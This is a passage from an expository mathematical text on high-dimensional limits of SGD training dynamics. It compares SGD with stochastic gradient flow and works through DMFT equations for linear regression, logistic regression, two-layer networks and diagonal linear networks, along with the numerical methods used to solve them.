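To control this dependence, Fan and Wang let the batches arrive at the times of a Poisson process. The number of times a given sample is picked in an epoch is then exactly Poisson with mean 1, and the covariance between the counts for two samples is about $\kappa/n$. As the first section showed, the empirical distribution of exchangeable variables becomes deterministic when this kind of covariance goes to zero. It does so when $\kappa$ is of order $n^\alpha$ for any $\alpha<1$. With 8000 samples and batches of 20, the covariance is about 0.0025.

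The rest of the proof builds on the one for gradient flow. Fan and Wang divide time into short intervals of length $h$ and compute all gradients within an interval at its starting point. SGD then becomes gradient descent with each sample weighted by the random number of times it is picked in the interval. These weights are independent of $X$, so they can enter AMP the same way the label noise does. Freezing the gradients causes a mean squared error per coordinate of order $h$, uniformly in the dimension, and $h$ goes to zero after $n$ and $d$ go to infinity.

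If we measure time in epochs, a constant learning rate and the batch size therefore enter the limit only through $\tau$. A learning rate of 1 with single samples and a learning rate of 100 with batches of 100 should give the same curves when $n$ is large. In a simulation with 8000 samples, Fan and Wang found close agreement between single-sample SGD and SGD with batches of $n^{1/3}=20$. They connect this to reports from deep learning that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters more than the batch size alone.

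The rule fails when a batch is a fixed fraction of the data. If each update uses half of the samples, an epoch has two updates, and SGD picks a sample 0, 1 or 2 times with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Time also stays discrete in the limit, because a single update moves every coordinate by order one. Gerbelot and colleagues proved the limit for this case, using a model where each sample enters each batch independently with probability $b$. The sum over picks then becomes a sum over updates, with each term multiplied by a random 0 or 1. Over the $1/b$ updates of an epoch, the number of times a sample is picked has variance $1-b$ and approaches a Poisson variable as $b\to0$. However, their theorem covers a fixed number of updates, while the number of updates in an epoch grows with $n$ when $\alpha<1$, so Fan and Wang's result does not follow from it.

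Physicists had already derived the equations for proportional batches. Nishiyama and Imaizumi explain that the noise in those equations vanishes as the step size goes to zero, which is why Mignacco and colleagues studied persistent SGD, a modified algorithm that keeps noise in the continuous-time limit. Ordinary SGD also keeps its noise in that limit when the batches are smaller and the scaling above is used.

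### Replacing the jumps by Brownian noise

A common way to analyse SGD is to replace it by a diffusion with the same drift and covariance, called stochastic gradient flow (SGF) or the stochastic modified equation. Nishiyama and Imaizumi study

$$d\theta^t=-\Big(\lambda\theta^t+\frac1\delta X^\top\ell(X\theta^t;z)\Big)dt+\sqrt{\frac\tau\delta}\,\sum_{i=1}^nx_i\,\ell(r_i^t;z_i)\,dB_i^t ,$$

with one independent Brownian motion $B_i$ per sample and the same $\tau=\eta/\kappa$, which they call the temperature. One unit of time is $d/\eta$ updates, so an epoch lasts $\tau\delta$ units. In one unit, SGD picks a sample $1/(\tau\delta)$ times on average and moves its prediction by $-\tau\ell$ each time. If $\ell$ hardly changes in the meantime, the total has mean $-\ell/\delta$ and variance $\tau\ell^2/\delta$. The SGF matches both numbers.

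The limiting prediction process has the matching Brownian term:

$$r^t=w^t-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,\ell(r^s;z)\,\big(ds+\sqrt{\tau\delta}\,dB^s\big).$$

At $\tau=0$ the noise disappears and the equation for gradient flow remains.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove $W_2$ convergence of the finite-time tuples, for coordinates and for predictions, up to some time $T_*>0$. If $\ell$ is linear in the prediction, as in linear regression, $T_*$ is infinite. Otherwise they guarantee convergence only up to a time of order $\delta^2/(\tau^2M^7k^2)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, $k$ is the number of neurons, and $M$ bounds the Lipschitz constants of $\ell$ and its first two derivatives.

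The short horizon seems to come from the proof. Differentiating the equation for $r^t$ with respect to a push produces the derivative of a Brownian path, which does not exist as an ordinary function. Nishiyama and Imaizumi remove it with Stein's lemma, which introduces terms with second derivatives of $\ell$ that are hard to bound. They believe the solution exists for all times. Fan and Wang prove this for the same SGF limit, using their operator definition, and obtain almost sure convergence up to any fixed time. The two papers make different assumptions, but where both sets hold, the restriction to $T_*$ is unnecessary.

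The theorem covers functions of the whole tuple, not only averages at single times. This matters for sampling noise because no collection of single-time averages determines the mean squared displacement $\frac1d\sum_j(\theta_j^{t+h}-\theta_j^t)^2$. For small $h$, this displacement is of order $h$ under SGD and SGF, and of order $h^2$ under gradient flow.

### Where SGD and the diffusion agree

The noise has the same mean and variance in the two limits but a different distribution. The simplest comparison is for squared loss with far fewer samples than parameters. The samples are then nearly orthogonal, so training on one sample changes only that sample's prediction. Without weight decay, each time SGD picks a sample, it multiplies that sample's residual $e=r-y$ by $1-\tau$, so after $t$ epochs the residual is $e=(1-\tau)^{N^t}e_0$. Under SGF, with time also in epochs, $de=-\tau e\,(dt+dB)$,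 which gives $e=e_0\exp(-\tau t-\tau^2t/2-\tau B^t)$. The table compares the two residuals after one epoch, with $\tau=0.8$ and $e_0=1$.

| | SGD | SGF | Gradient flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean residual | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared residual | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Mean fourth power | 0.37 | 1.90 | 0.04 |
| Fraction of samples with residual below 0.25 | 63% | 37% | 0% |

SGD and SGF have exactly the same training loss, about twice that of gradient flow. But SGD leaves 37% of the residuals at their initial value of 1 and reduces the others to 0.2 or less, while SGF spreads the residuals over a continuous range, with a few very large values.

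Fan and Wang show that the agreement holds for least squares at any ratio $\delta$. The prediction equation is then linear, so the second moments of the predictions depend only on the mean and covariance of the noise. The equation for a coordinate depends only on these second moments and the average responses, so the limiting law of the coordinates is the same for SGD and SGF with any separable regulariser, as are the training and test errors. In their simulation with $n=8000$, $d=10000$, single-sample batches and $\eta=0.8$, the norm of the parameters, the overlap with the true parameter and the training loss agreed closely between SGD and SGF. The fraction of samples with a prediction between $-1$ and $1$ differed, as the theory predicted.

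This explains an initially surprising result. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for least squares, a still simpler diffusion reproduces the loss curves of SGD at learning rates that are not small. In this diffusion, called "homogenized SGD", the strength of the noise depends only on the current training loss, not on each sample's own residual. The paper cites a 2019 result by Yaida that, in a fixed dimension, no small-learning-rate limit of SGD has nontrivial random behaviour. In high dimension, the parameters keep moving randomly while summary quantities such as the loss become almost deterministic. The loss follows a Volterra equation, an integral equation in which the current loss depends on all past losses, and this equation matched a single run of SGD on MNIST images.

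*Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) uses homogenized SGD to derive formulas for the training and population risks. Comparing SGD with this diffusion requires fairly strong assumptions on the data matrix and the targets, but deriving the Volterra equation from the diffusion requires weaker ones. Nishiyama and Imaizumi recover equivalent equations from the SGF limit.

### Nonlinear losses and different minima

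If $\ell$ is nonlinear, the average curvature $\Gamma$ and the other averages depend on the full distribution of the predictions, and SGD and SGF no longer have the same limit, even for the norm or the loss.

SGD and SGF approach each other and gradient flow at small learning rates. On the time scale of gradient flow, the noise in a prediction has variance $\tau\ell^2/\delta$ per unit time, which vanishes as $\tau \to 0$. A learning rate counts as small here if it is small compared with the batch size, so 10 is small for batches of 1000. Fan and Wang compared learning rates of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 for single-sample SGD on a tanh neuron. SGF approximated SGD accurately at 0.5 and less accurately at the larger rates.

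Two further simulations examine the solution that training reaches. Both use $n=8000$, $d=10000$, single-sample batches, a learning rate of 3 and a ridge penalty of 0.1. The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above. Fan and Wang trained with SGD or SGF for four epochs, then switched to gradient flow until convergence, and averaged the results over 10 trials.

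In the first experiment the neuron was $\tanh(x^\top\theta)$ and the labels were $\tanh(x^\top\theta^*+\varepsilon)$, with noise $\varepsilon$ of variance 0.1. SGD and SGF drifted apart during the four epochs, but after the switch their norms and overlaps became close again. Fan and Wang infer that the two methods were oscillating differently around minima with similar statistics.

The second experiment used $\sin(x^\top\theta)$ with labels $\sin(x^\top\theta^*)+\varepsilon$, and the difference persisted after the switch. SGD ended with a higher overlap with $\theta^*$ and a smaller norm than SGF. The limit equations predicted this difference, so it is a systematic effect of the type of noise rather than chance in individual runs. The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, since the gradient of the Huber loss has a kink. One example at one learning rate is also not enough to determine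 when SGD will find the better minimum, which Fan and Wang leave as an open question.

### One-pass training

The oldest high-dimensional theory of SGD concerns one-pass training, where every update uses fresh samples. It corresponds to $\delta\to\infty$ at fixed $\tau$. In units of $d/\eta$ updates an epoch lasts $\tau\delta$, so within any fixed time SGD hardly ever picks a sample twice. The memory terms vanish and the prediction on a sample is just $w^t$. A coordinate follows

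$$d\theta^t=-\big((\lambda+\Gamma^t)\,\theta^t+R_\ell(t,*)\,\theta^*\big)dt+\sqrt{\tau\,\mathbb E[\ell(w^t,w^*;z)^2]}\;dW^t ,$$

where $W$ is a Brownian motion. The same limit for gradient flow had no noise term.

From this equation one gets a closed system of ordinary differential equations for the overlaps $\mathbb E[(\theta^t)^2]$ and $\mathbb E[\theta^t\theta^*]$. In linear regression with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and no weight decay, the squared error $e=\mathbb E[(\theta^t-\theta^*)^2]$ satisfies

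$$\dot e=-2e+\tau\,(e+\sigma^2).$$

As more samples arrive, the error converges to $\tau\sigma^2/(2-\tau)$ if $\tau<2$ and diverges otherwise. For $\tau=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$ the limit is 1/3, whereas gradient flow on the population loss would bring the error to zero.

Saad and Solla derived equations of this type for two-layer networks in 1995. Wang, Mattingly and Lu proved scaling limits for one-pass regression and principal component analysis in 2017, and later authors used their techniques to make the network equations rigorous. In 2022 Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath extended the theory to more general models and learning rates, and found diffusion limits near critical points of the loss. Fan and Wang's limit connects these results to training on a fixed dataset. In their simulations with $d=4000$, the overlap curves approached the one-pass curve as $n/d$ rose from 0.5 to 20.

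Reusing samples can also let SGD learn a target that one-pass SGD misses. With squared loss, $\ell=(\varphi(r)-y)\varphi'(r)$. If the parameters start uncorrelated with $\theta^*$, the gradient on a fresh sample is linear in the label $y$, so it carries no information about the direction of $\theta^*$ when $\mathbb E[w^*y]=0$. Fan and Wang show that the overlap then stays at zero in the limit for any number of samples proportional to $d$. When SGD picks a sample a second time, however, it evaluates $\ell$ at a prediction that the first pick has already shifted by $-\tau\ell$, and the result is a nonlinear function of $y$.

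For example, let $y=\sin w^*-0.607\,w^*$ with $w^*$ a standard Gaussian. The correlation $\mathbb E[w^*y]$ is zero because $\mathbb E[w^*\sin w^*]=e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$. But the label still contains information about $w^*$, since labels above 0.24 occur only when $w^*$ is negative. Fan and Wang find that, for most activation functions, the overlap under multi-pass SGD initially grows like $t^2$ whenever $\mathbb E[w^*\mid y]$ is not identically zero. The growth is quadratic because it requires SGD to use the same sample at least twice, and after a tenth of an epoch this has happened for only about 0.5% of the samples.

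## Solving the limit equations and predicting a finite training run

Nobody can solve the limit equations for a nonlinear model by hand. But Celentano and colleagues' existence proof uses a loop from the correlation and response functions to the processes and back, and this loop also works as a numerical method. Physicists solve such equations the same way. Roy, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems*, describe a general method and test it on an ecosystem model, where interacting species take the place of coordinates.

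### The loop

For example, for gradient flow for one neuron with weight decay, we use a time step $h$ and a grid $t_i=ih$ that ends at time $T=Kh$. Each unknown function of two times becomes a $(K+1)\times(K+1)$ matrix.

1. Guess $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$, for example the values they would have if the parameters never moved.
2. Draw $M$ Gaussian vectors $(w^{t_0},\dots,w^{t_K})$ with covariance $C_\theta$, and a noise value $z$ for each. Compute each prediction path forward in time:
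$$r^{t_i}=w^{t_i}-\frac h\delta\sum_{j<i}R_\theta(t_i,t_j)\,\ell(r^{t_j};z).$$
3. On each path, compute the derivatives $D_{ij}=\partial\ell(r^{t_i};z)/\partial w^{t_j}$ for $j<i$ from
$$D_{ij}=-\frac1\delta\,\ell'(r^{t_i};z)\Big(R_\theta(t_i,t_j)\,\ell'(r^{t_j};z)+h\sum_{j<l<i}R_\theta(t_i,t_l)\,D_{lj}\Big).$$
Averaging over the $M$ paths gives $C_\ell$, $R_\ell$ and $\Gamma$.
4. Put these into the coordinate equation and compute a new $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$. If weight decay is the only penalty, the equation is linear and matrix algebra is enough. For other penalties, simulate $M$ paths of $\theta$ too.
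5. Take a weighted average of the old and new functions, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi use 8000 paths, a time step of 0.05 and a weight of 0.8 on the new functions, and the loop converges in about 10 rounds. Fan and Wang use 10,000 paths and the same time step. For SGF, step 2 adds a Brownian increment at each grid point. For SGD, step 2 uses only the times at which SGD picks the sample. SGD picks a typical sample four times over four epochs, whereas the sum for gradient flow has up to 80 terms, so SGD is the fastest of the three to simulate.

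The equations are causal, so one can also solve them without the guess. The known value of $C_\theta$ at time zero determines the predictions at time zero, which determine the coordinates at $t_1$, and so on. One carries all $M$ paths forward together and extends every matrix by one row per step, drawing each new $w^{t_i}$ conditional on the earlier ones. Causality also explains why the loop works even from a bad guess. Without the averaging in step 5, and apart from sampling error, each round makes at least one more row correct.

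Step 3 takes the most computation, about $K^3/6$ multiplications per path, or $1.3\times10^{10}$ per round with $K=200$ and 10,000 paths. Training the real model by gradient descent on the same grid takes $2ndK$ multiplications, or $8\times10^8$ for $n=2048$ and $d=1024$, so at this size running the experiment takes less computation than predicting it. The computation needed for the prediction does not grow with $n$ and $d$, but it increases eightfold when the training time doubles.

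The responses can be computed with fewer operations. *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks* (2023) mentions Novikov's theorem, a version of Stein's lemma for Gaussian processes, as an alternative to integrating the derivatives. The theorem expresses the average derivatives through the correlations between $\ell(r^{t_i};z)$ and the $w^{t_j}$, which require only about $K^2$ operations per path, but it also requires inverting the covariance matrix of $w$. Under gradient flow the paths are smooth, so on a fine grid neighbouring values are almost equal, the matrix is nearly singular, and inverting it amplifies the sampling error.

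The limit equations for linear models can be solved without sampling. The response functions satisfy equations that do not involve the correlations, so *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) first iterates the response matrices until they converge and then solves for the correlation matrices.

### Three errors to keep apart

If a predicted curve differs from the measured one, the cause may be the time step, the number of simulated paths or the size of the real system.

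The time-step error is proportional to $h$ for gradient flow. In linear regression with unlimited data and no label noise, the squared error per coordinate at $t=1$ should be $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ times its initial value. A step of 0.05 gives $0.95^{40}\approx0.129$, and a step of 0.025 gives 0.132, which halves the error. If the real run is gradient descent with a fixed step, using that step in the equations removes this error.

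The Monte Carlo error decreases like $1/\sqrt M$, so with 10,000 paths, the average of a quantity with variance 1 has a standard error of 0.01. Repeating the calculation with another random seed shows how large the error is. The simulated paths are exchangeable particles that interact only through their averages, so the solver also relies on propagation of chaos, with $M$ as the number of particles.

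Both errors come from the solver, and one can reduce them until the predicted curve stops changing. The remaining error, the finite-size error, is the difference between the limit and a real system. Averaging over many runs removes its random part but not its systematic part. Using the SGF equations to predict SGD adds a fourth error, the difference between the two limits, which does not vanish as the system grows.

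### Linear regression in full

Linear regression is a good test for a solver because its limit equations have an explicit solution. Let $\delta=2$, $\theta^0=0$, and $y=X\theta^*+z$, where the entries of $\theta^*$ have mean square $\rho^2$ and the label noise $z$ has variance $\sigma^2$. There is no weight decay, and training and test error are mean squared errors without a factor of one half.

For squared loss $\Gamma=1$, and the response functions depend only on the time difference:

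$$R_\theta'(t)=-R_\theta(t)-\int_0^tR_\ell(t-s)R_\theta(s)\,ds,\qquad R_\ell(t)=-\frac12\Big(R_\theta(t)+\int_0^tR_\theta(t-s)R_\ell(s)\,ds\Big).$$

A Laplace transform turns these integrals into products. Let $r(p)=\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}R_\theta(t)\,dt$, and let $q(p)$ be the same transform of $R_\ell$. Since $R_\theta(0)=1$, the two equations become $pr-1=-r-qr$ and $q=-\frac12r(1+q)$. Eliminating $q$ leaves

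$$p\,r^2+(2p+1)\,r-2=0 .$$

This is the equation for $r(p)=\int\frac{d\mu(x)}{x+p}$, where $\mu$ is the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/\delta$. Its density at $\delta=2$ is

$$\mu(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-x)(x-\lambda_-)}}{\pi x},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\Big(1\pm\frac1{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 ,$$

so the eigenvalues lie between 0.086 and 2.914. Hence $R_\theta(t)=\int e^{-xt}d\mu(x)$, which is the limit of the average diagonal entry of $e^{-tX^\top X/\delta}$, as expected. Three averages are enough for what follows: $x$ has mean 1, $x^2$ has mean 1.5, and $1/x$ has mean $r(0)=2$.

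The errors follow by treating each eigenvector separately. Along one with eigenvalue $x$, gradient flow has learned a fraction $1-e^{-xt}$ of the true parameter by time $t$, and the same fraction of the error that label noise causes in the least-squares solution, which has variance $\sigma^2/(2x)$. Therefore

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=\sigma^2+\int\Big(\rho^2e^{-2xt}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2x}\,(1-e^{-xt})^2\Big)d\mu(x),$$

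$$E_{\text{train}}(t)=\frac{\sigma^2}2+\int\Big(\rho^2x+\frac{\sigma^2}2\Big)e^{-2xt}\,d\mu(x).$$

The constant $\sigma^2/2$ in the training error is noise the model cannot fit, because with $n=2d$ the predictions lie in a subspace with only half the dimension of the space of label vectors.

Both errors start at $\rho^2+\sigma^2$. At $t=0$, the noise term in the test error has zero slope because it is quadratic in $t$ there, and the signal term has slope $-2\rho^2\int x\,d\mu=-2\rho^2$. The training error has slope $-2\int(\rho^2x^2+\frac{\sigma^2}2x)\,d\mu=-3\rho^2-\sigma^2$, which is steeper by $\rho^2+\sigma^2$ because each sample affects its own prediction. As $t\to\infty$, the exponentials vanish, so the test error tends to $\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}2\cdot2=2\sigma^2$ and the training error to $0.5\sigma^2$.

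For $\rho^2=\sigma^2=1$, the test error falls from 2 to a minimum of about 1.42 near $t=1.24$, then rises back to 2. At the minimum, the training error is about 0.70, well above its final value of 0.5. Stopping at the minimum removes 58% of the test error above the noise floor of 1, while training to convergence gives no improvement over the zero predictor.

The solution also gives the whole histogram of the pairs $(\theta_j^t,\theta_j^*)$. At time $t$, they look like draws in which $\theta^t$ is $(1-R_\theta(t))\,\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise. At the end of training, each coordinate is its true value plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

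### The Volterra equations for SGF

Minibatch noise adds one term to each error. The noise in the SGF has covariance $\frac\tau\delta\sum_ix_ix_i^\top(r_i-y_i)^2$ per unit time. In the limit one can replace each squared residual by the mean, $E_{\text{train}}$, which leaves $\tau E_{\text{train}}X^\top X/\delta$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $x$ thus receives fresh variance at rate $\tau xE_{\text{train}}(s)$ at each time $s$, and this variance decays by a factor $e^{-2x(t-s)}$ by time $t$. Define $H_i(t)=\int x^ie^{-2xt}d\mu(x)$, and let $E^0$ denote an error under gradient flow. Then

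$$E_{\text{train}}(t)=E^0_{\text{train}}(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_2(t-s)\,E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds,$$

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=E^0_{\text{test}}(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)\,E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds .$$

Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive these equations from the DMFT system using Laplace transforms, without assuming that the squared residuals can be replaced by their mean. The first is a Volterra equation for a single function, which a computer can solve almost instantly by stepping forward in time. The second then requires only an integral. SGD has the same errors for least squares, so the equations apply to it too.

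The final values need only the total weight of each kernel. Both $\int_0^\infty H_2\,dt=\int\frac x2\,d\mu$ and $\int_0^\infty H_1\,dt=\int\frac12\,d\mu$ equal $1/2$. Letting $t\to\infty$ in the first equation gives $E_{\text{train}}=0.5\sigma^2+\frac\tau2E_{\text{train}}$, and therefore

$$E_{\text{train}}(\infty)=\frac{0.5\,\sigma^2}{1-\tau/2},\qquad E_{\text{test}}(\infty)=2\sigma^2+\frac\tau2\,E_{\text{train}}(\infty).$$

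| | Test error | Training error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial slope, gradient flow | $-2\rho^2$ | $-3\rho^2-\sigma^2$ |
| Initial slope, SGF with $\tau=1$ | $\sigma^2-\rho^2$ | $(\sigma^2-3\rho^2)/2$ |
| Final value, gradient flow | $2\sigma^2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ |
| Final value, SGF with $\tau=1$ | $2.5\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |

With $\rho^2=\sigma^2$ and $\tau=1$, the test error starts flat because the sampling noise cancels the initial progress. The final training and test errors grow without bound as $\tau$ approaches 2. For $\tau\ge 2$, the feedback from training error to noise and back has a gain of at least one, so no finite final value exists. The threshold is the same for every $\delta$ because the mean eigenvalue is always 1. Each time SGD picks a sample, it multiplies that sample's residual by $1-\tau$, which increases its magnitude when $\tau>2$. A learning rate of more than twice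 the batch size is therefore unstable here.

### Checking the limit at finite size

For Gaussian data we can check the final value without simulating anything. If $n>d$, gradient flow converges to the least-squares solution, whose test error for given data is $\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}d\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X)^{-1}$, averaged over the label noise. The mean of the inverse matrix is known exactly: it is $\frac d{n-d-1}$ times the identity. The average test error is therefore

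$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac d{n-d-1}\Big).$$

With $n=2d$, this is $2.111\,\sigma^2$ at $d=10$ and $2.010\,\sigma^2$ at $d=100$. The limit is $2\sigma^2$, so the systematic error is $\sigma^2/(d-1)$. At the start of training, the average slope of the test error is exactly $-2\rho^2$ at every size, and the average slope of the training error is $-(3+2/n)\rho^2-\sigma^2$.

A single run can be much further off than this. For fixed $X$ and Gaussian label noise, the excess test error is a quadratic form in the noise, with variance $\frac{2\sigma^4}{d^2}\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X)^{-2}$. This is about $4\sigma^4/d$ at $\delta=2$, so at $d=100$ the test error has a standard deviation of about $0.2\sigma^2$ across datasets, twenty times the systematic error. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to $0.06\sigma^2$, still six times the systematic error. So a simulation at this size that misses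 the predicted curve by a few percent is not evidence against the limit.

### A nonlinear test: logistic regression

Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested the full procedure on a model with no explicit solution. Their data are Gaussian with $d=1024$ and $n=2048$. The labels are $y=\operatorname{sign}(x^\top\theta^*+z)$, where the entries of $\theta^*$ are standard Gaussians and the noise $z$ has variance 0.01. They used SGD with batches of 10 to train a logistic regression with weight decay 0.01, varied the learning rate to change $\tau$, and ran ten trials on independent data for each setting. They measured the fraction of misclassified samples in the training data and in fresh data.

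The training error is then the fraction of simulated paths on which $r^t$ has the wrong sign. The test error needs no further sampling. On a fresh sample, $w^t$ and $w^*+z$ are jointly Gaussian, and two centred Gaussian variables with correlation $c$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. Here

$$c=\frac{C_\theta(t,*)}{\sqrt{1.01\;C_\theta(t,t)}},\qquad C_\theta(t,*)=\mathbb E[\theta^t\theta^*].$$

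Even a parameter vector that points exactly along $\theta^*$ has $c=1/\sqrt{1.01}$, so it misclassifies 3.2% of fresh samples.

The jump in the labels complicates step 3, because the coordinate equation needs the average derivative $R_\ell(t,*)$ of $\ell$ with respect to $w^*$. Nishiyama and Imaizumi avoid differentiating by using Stein's lemma, which gives

$$R_\ell(t_i,*)=\frac1{\rho^2}\Big(\mathbb E\big[w^*\ell(r^{t_i},w^*;z)\big]-\Gamma^{t_i}C_\theta(t_i,*)-h\sum_{j<i}R_\ell(t_i,t_j)\,C_\theta(t_j,*)\Big).$$

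(Their printed formula lacks the $\Gamma$ term and has $C_\ell$ in place of $C_\theta$, apparently by mistake. In linear regression with unlimited data the derivative must be $-1$, and the version above gives this value.)

The predicted curves for both errors agree well with the averages over the ten trials at every temperature tested. This is encouraging because the theorem does not cover labels that jump, and the equations describe SGF while the experiment used SGD. But the comparison is only a plot at a single size, with no measured discrepancy, so we cannot tell how much of any small gap comes from finite size and how much from replacing SGD by a diffusion.

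### Feature learning and overfitting at separate times

The equations can also answer questions that simulations leave open, because one can study how their solution scales with a parameter. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, ask whether a larger network overfits earlier or later. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^ma_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

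with both layers trainable and each $w_i$ kept at length 1. It trains by gradient flow on squared loss, and the noisy labels depend on the input through a single direction. They first let $n$ and $d$ grow at fixed width $m$, which gives a DMFT system, and then let $m$ grow in that system with the number of samples per first-layer weight, $n/(md)$, held fixed.

Montanari and Urbani make the second limit tractable by replacing the error on each sample, a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance. The covariance depends on the weights only through the $a_i$ and the inner products of the $w_i$ with each other and with the target direction, so the resulting equations are simpler than those for the original network. They are exact for the Gaussian model and approximate for the network, though they are reported to describe real networks well in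 simulations.

If the output weights $a_i$ start at order one, training on noisy labels goes through three regimes. The numerical solution that illustrates them uses 0.3 samples per first-layer weight, so the network has more than enough parameters to fit the noise.

| Training time | Training and test error | Average size of the output weights $a_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1 | Both fall together as the network finds the relevant direction | Order 1 |
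| Between 1 and $m$ | Training error falls slowly, test error stays nearly constant, and the gap is still small | Grows, but stays far below $\sqrt m$ |
| Order $m$ and beyond | Training error goes to zero and test error rises | Order $\sqrt m$ |

A rough count explains the scale $\sqrt m$. The neurons' contributions to fitting the noise in one label have roughly random signs, so $m$ terms of size $a/m$ add up to about $a/\sqrt m$. Fitting noise of order one therefore takes output weights of order $\sqrt m$. Weights of order one are enough to fit the signal, because the neurons can align with it and their contributions add up coherently.

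So larger networks overfit later, in this time unit. The network learns the feature long before it fits the noise, and the gap between the two grows in proportion to $m$. After this gap, the network loses what it had learned, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method, a linear predictor on features that do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The bias towards small weights that delays overfitting exists only if the weights start small enough.

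Most of this analysis consists of assuming a form for the solution on each time scale and checking that it satisfies the DMFT equations, which is not a proof. Montanari and Urbani do prove two simpler results that support the analysis, including a lower bound on when overfitting can begin.

### Diagonal linear networks

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, apply the same approach to a model where the equation for one coordinate is simple enough to read. A diagonal linear network computes a linear function $w^\top x$, but trains two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $w_j=\frac12(u_j^2-v_j^2)$. Suppose that all their entries start at $\alpha$ and that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ acts on the squared norms of $u$ and $v$. Gradient flow makes the product $u_jv_j$ decay as $\alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}$, whatever the data. Since $(u_j^2+v_j^2)^2=4w_j^2+4u_j^2v_j^2$,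 each coordinate then follows

$$\dot w=-\sqrt{w^2+\alpha^4e^{-2\lambda t}}\;g(t)-\lambda w,$$

where $g$ is the rescaled loss gradient for that coordinate. In the limit, $g$ contains Gaussian forcing and memory, as for the neuron. With unlimited data it is just $w-w^*$. The square root makes a coordinate's speed depend on its size, so small weights move slowly.

If $\alpha$ is large, the square root is nearly constant at first, and the network behaves like ordinary linear regression. It fits the data within a time of order $\alpha^{-2}$, with a dense solution that generalises poorly when there are fewer samples than parameters. Meanwhile, the penalty shrinks the term $\alpha^4e^{-2\lambda t}$, which reaches order one at $t\approx2\log(\alpha)/\lambda$. The dynamics then change within a time of order one, and the network moves to a sparse solution that generalises well. For $\alpha=10$ and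 $\lambda=0.1$, the network fits the data by about $t=0.01$, and the transition comes near $t=46$. This is an example of grokking, where test performance improves suddenly, long after the model has fitted its training data.

If $\alpha$ is small, the loss hardly changes at first while the weights grow exponentially from tiny values. With unlimited data, a coordinate with $|w^*|>\lambda$ reaches its full size at about

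$$t=\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{|w^*|-\lambda},$$

and the others die out. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a coordinate with true value 1 appears near $t=10$ and one with true value 0.5 near $t=23$. The network thus learns the coordinates one after another, the largest first.

With no penalty and fewer samples than parameters, the long-time analysis shows a trade-off in the choice of $\alpha$. Many parameter vectors fit the data exactly, and a smaller $\alpha$ selects one closer to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is better when the true parameter is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues had already found this dependence on $\alpha$ for any dataset. The DMFT equations also give the resulting test error and the speed of convergence. The loss decays exponentially, but more slowly for smaller $\alpha$, so the better solutions take longer to reach.

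Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove $W_2$ convergence of whole coordinate paths up to any fixed time, but only for a network that cuts off large values of $u_j^2$ and $v_j^2$, which keeps the gradients Lipschitz. They derive the time scales, final solutions and convergence rates heuristically. In simulations with $d=500$ and $\delta=0.5$, where a tenth of the true coefficients equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the results closely match these predictions. They also train on gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features. The final test errors agree closely with the theory, even though these features are far from independent Gaussians. The convergence rates do not match the theory, but they still fall as $\alpha$ decreases.

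## How large the system must be

The limit theorems imply that the difference between a finite system and its limit vanishes as the system grows, but the rate depends on what is compared. In the first section's model of mutually attracting particles, with $a=b=1$ and $n=100$, the law of one particle is within 0.0035 of its limit in $W_2$, but the average of the 100 particles has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its limiting value of zero. The $W_2$ distance between the empirical distribution and the limit is at least the distance between their means, so the root-mean-square of this $W_2$ distance is also at least 0.1.

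The law of one particle describes its value over many hypothetical runs, so fluctuations that differ between runs mostly cancel. The average and the empirical distribution describe a single run, which is usually what one wants to predict. In one dimension their errors are of similar size, but in higher dimensions the $W_2$ error of the empirical distribution can be far larger than the error of any particular average.

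### The price of a whole distribution

In the coupling proof for wide networks, the real neurons stay within order $1/\sqrt n$ of independent copies, where $n$ is now the number of neurons. What remains is the distance from $n$ independent draws to the distribution they came from. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound it for any distribution $\mu$ on $\mathbb R^D$ with enough moments:

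$$\mathbb E\big[W_2(\mu_n,\mu)^2\big]\le C\cdot\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}&D<4\\ n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)&D=4\\ n^{-2/D}&D>4.\end{cases}$$

"Enough" means a finite moment of some order $q>4$ if $D\le4$, or $q>2D/(D-2)$ if $D>4$. The constant $C$ depends on $D$, $q$ and the size of that moment.

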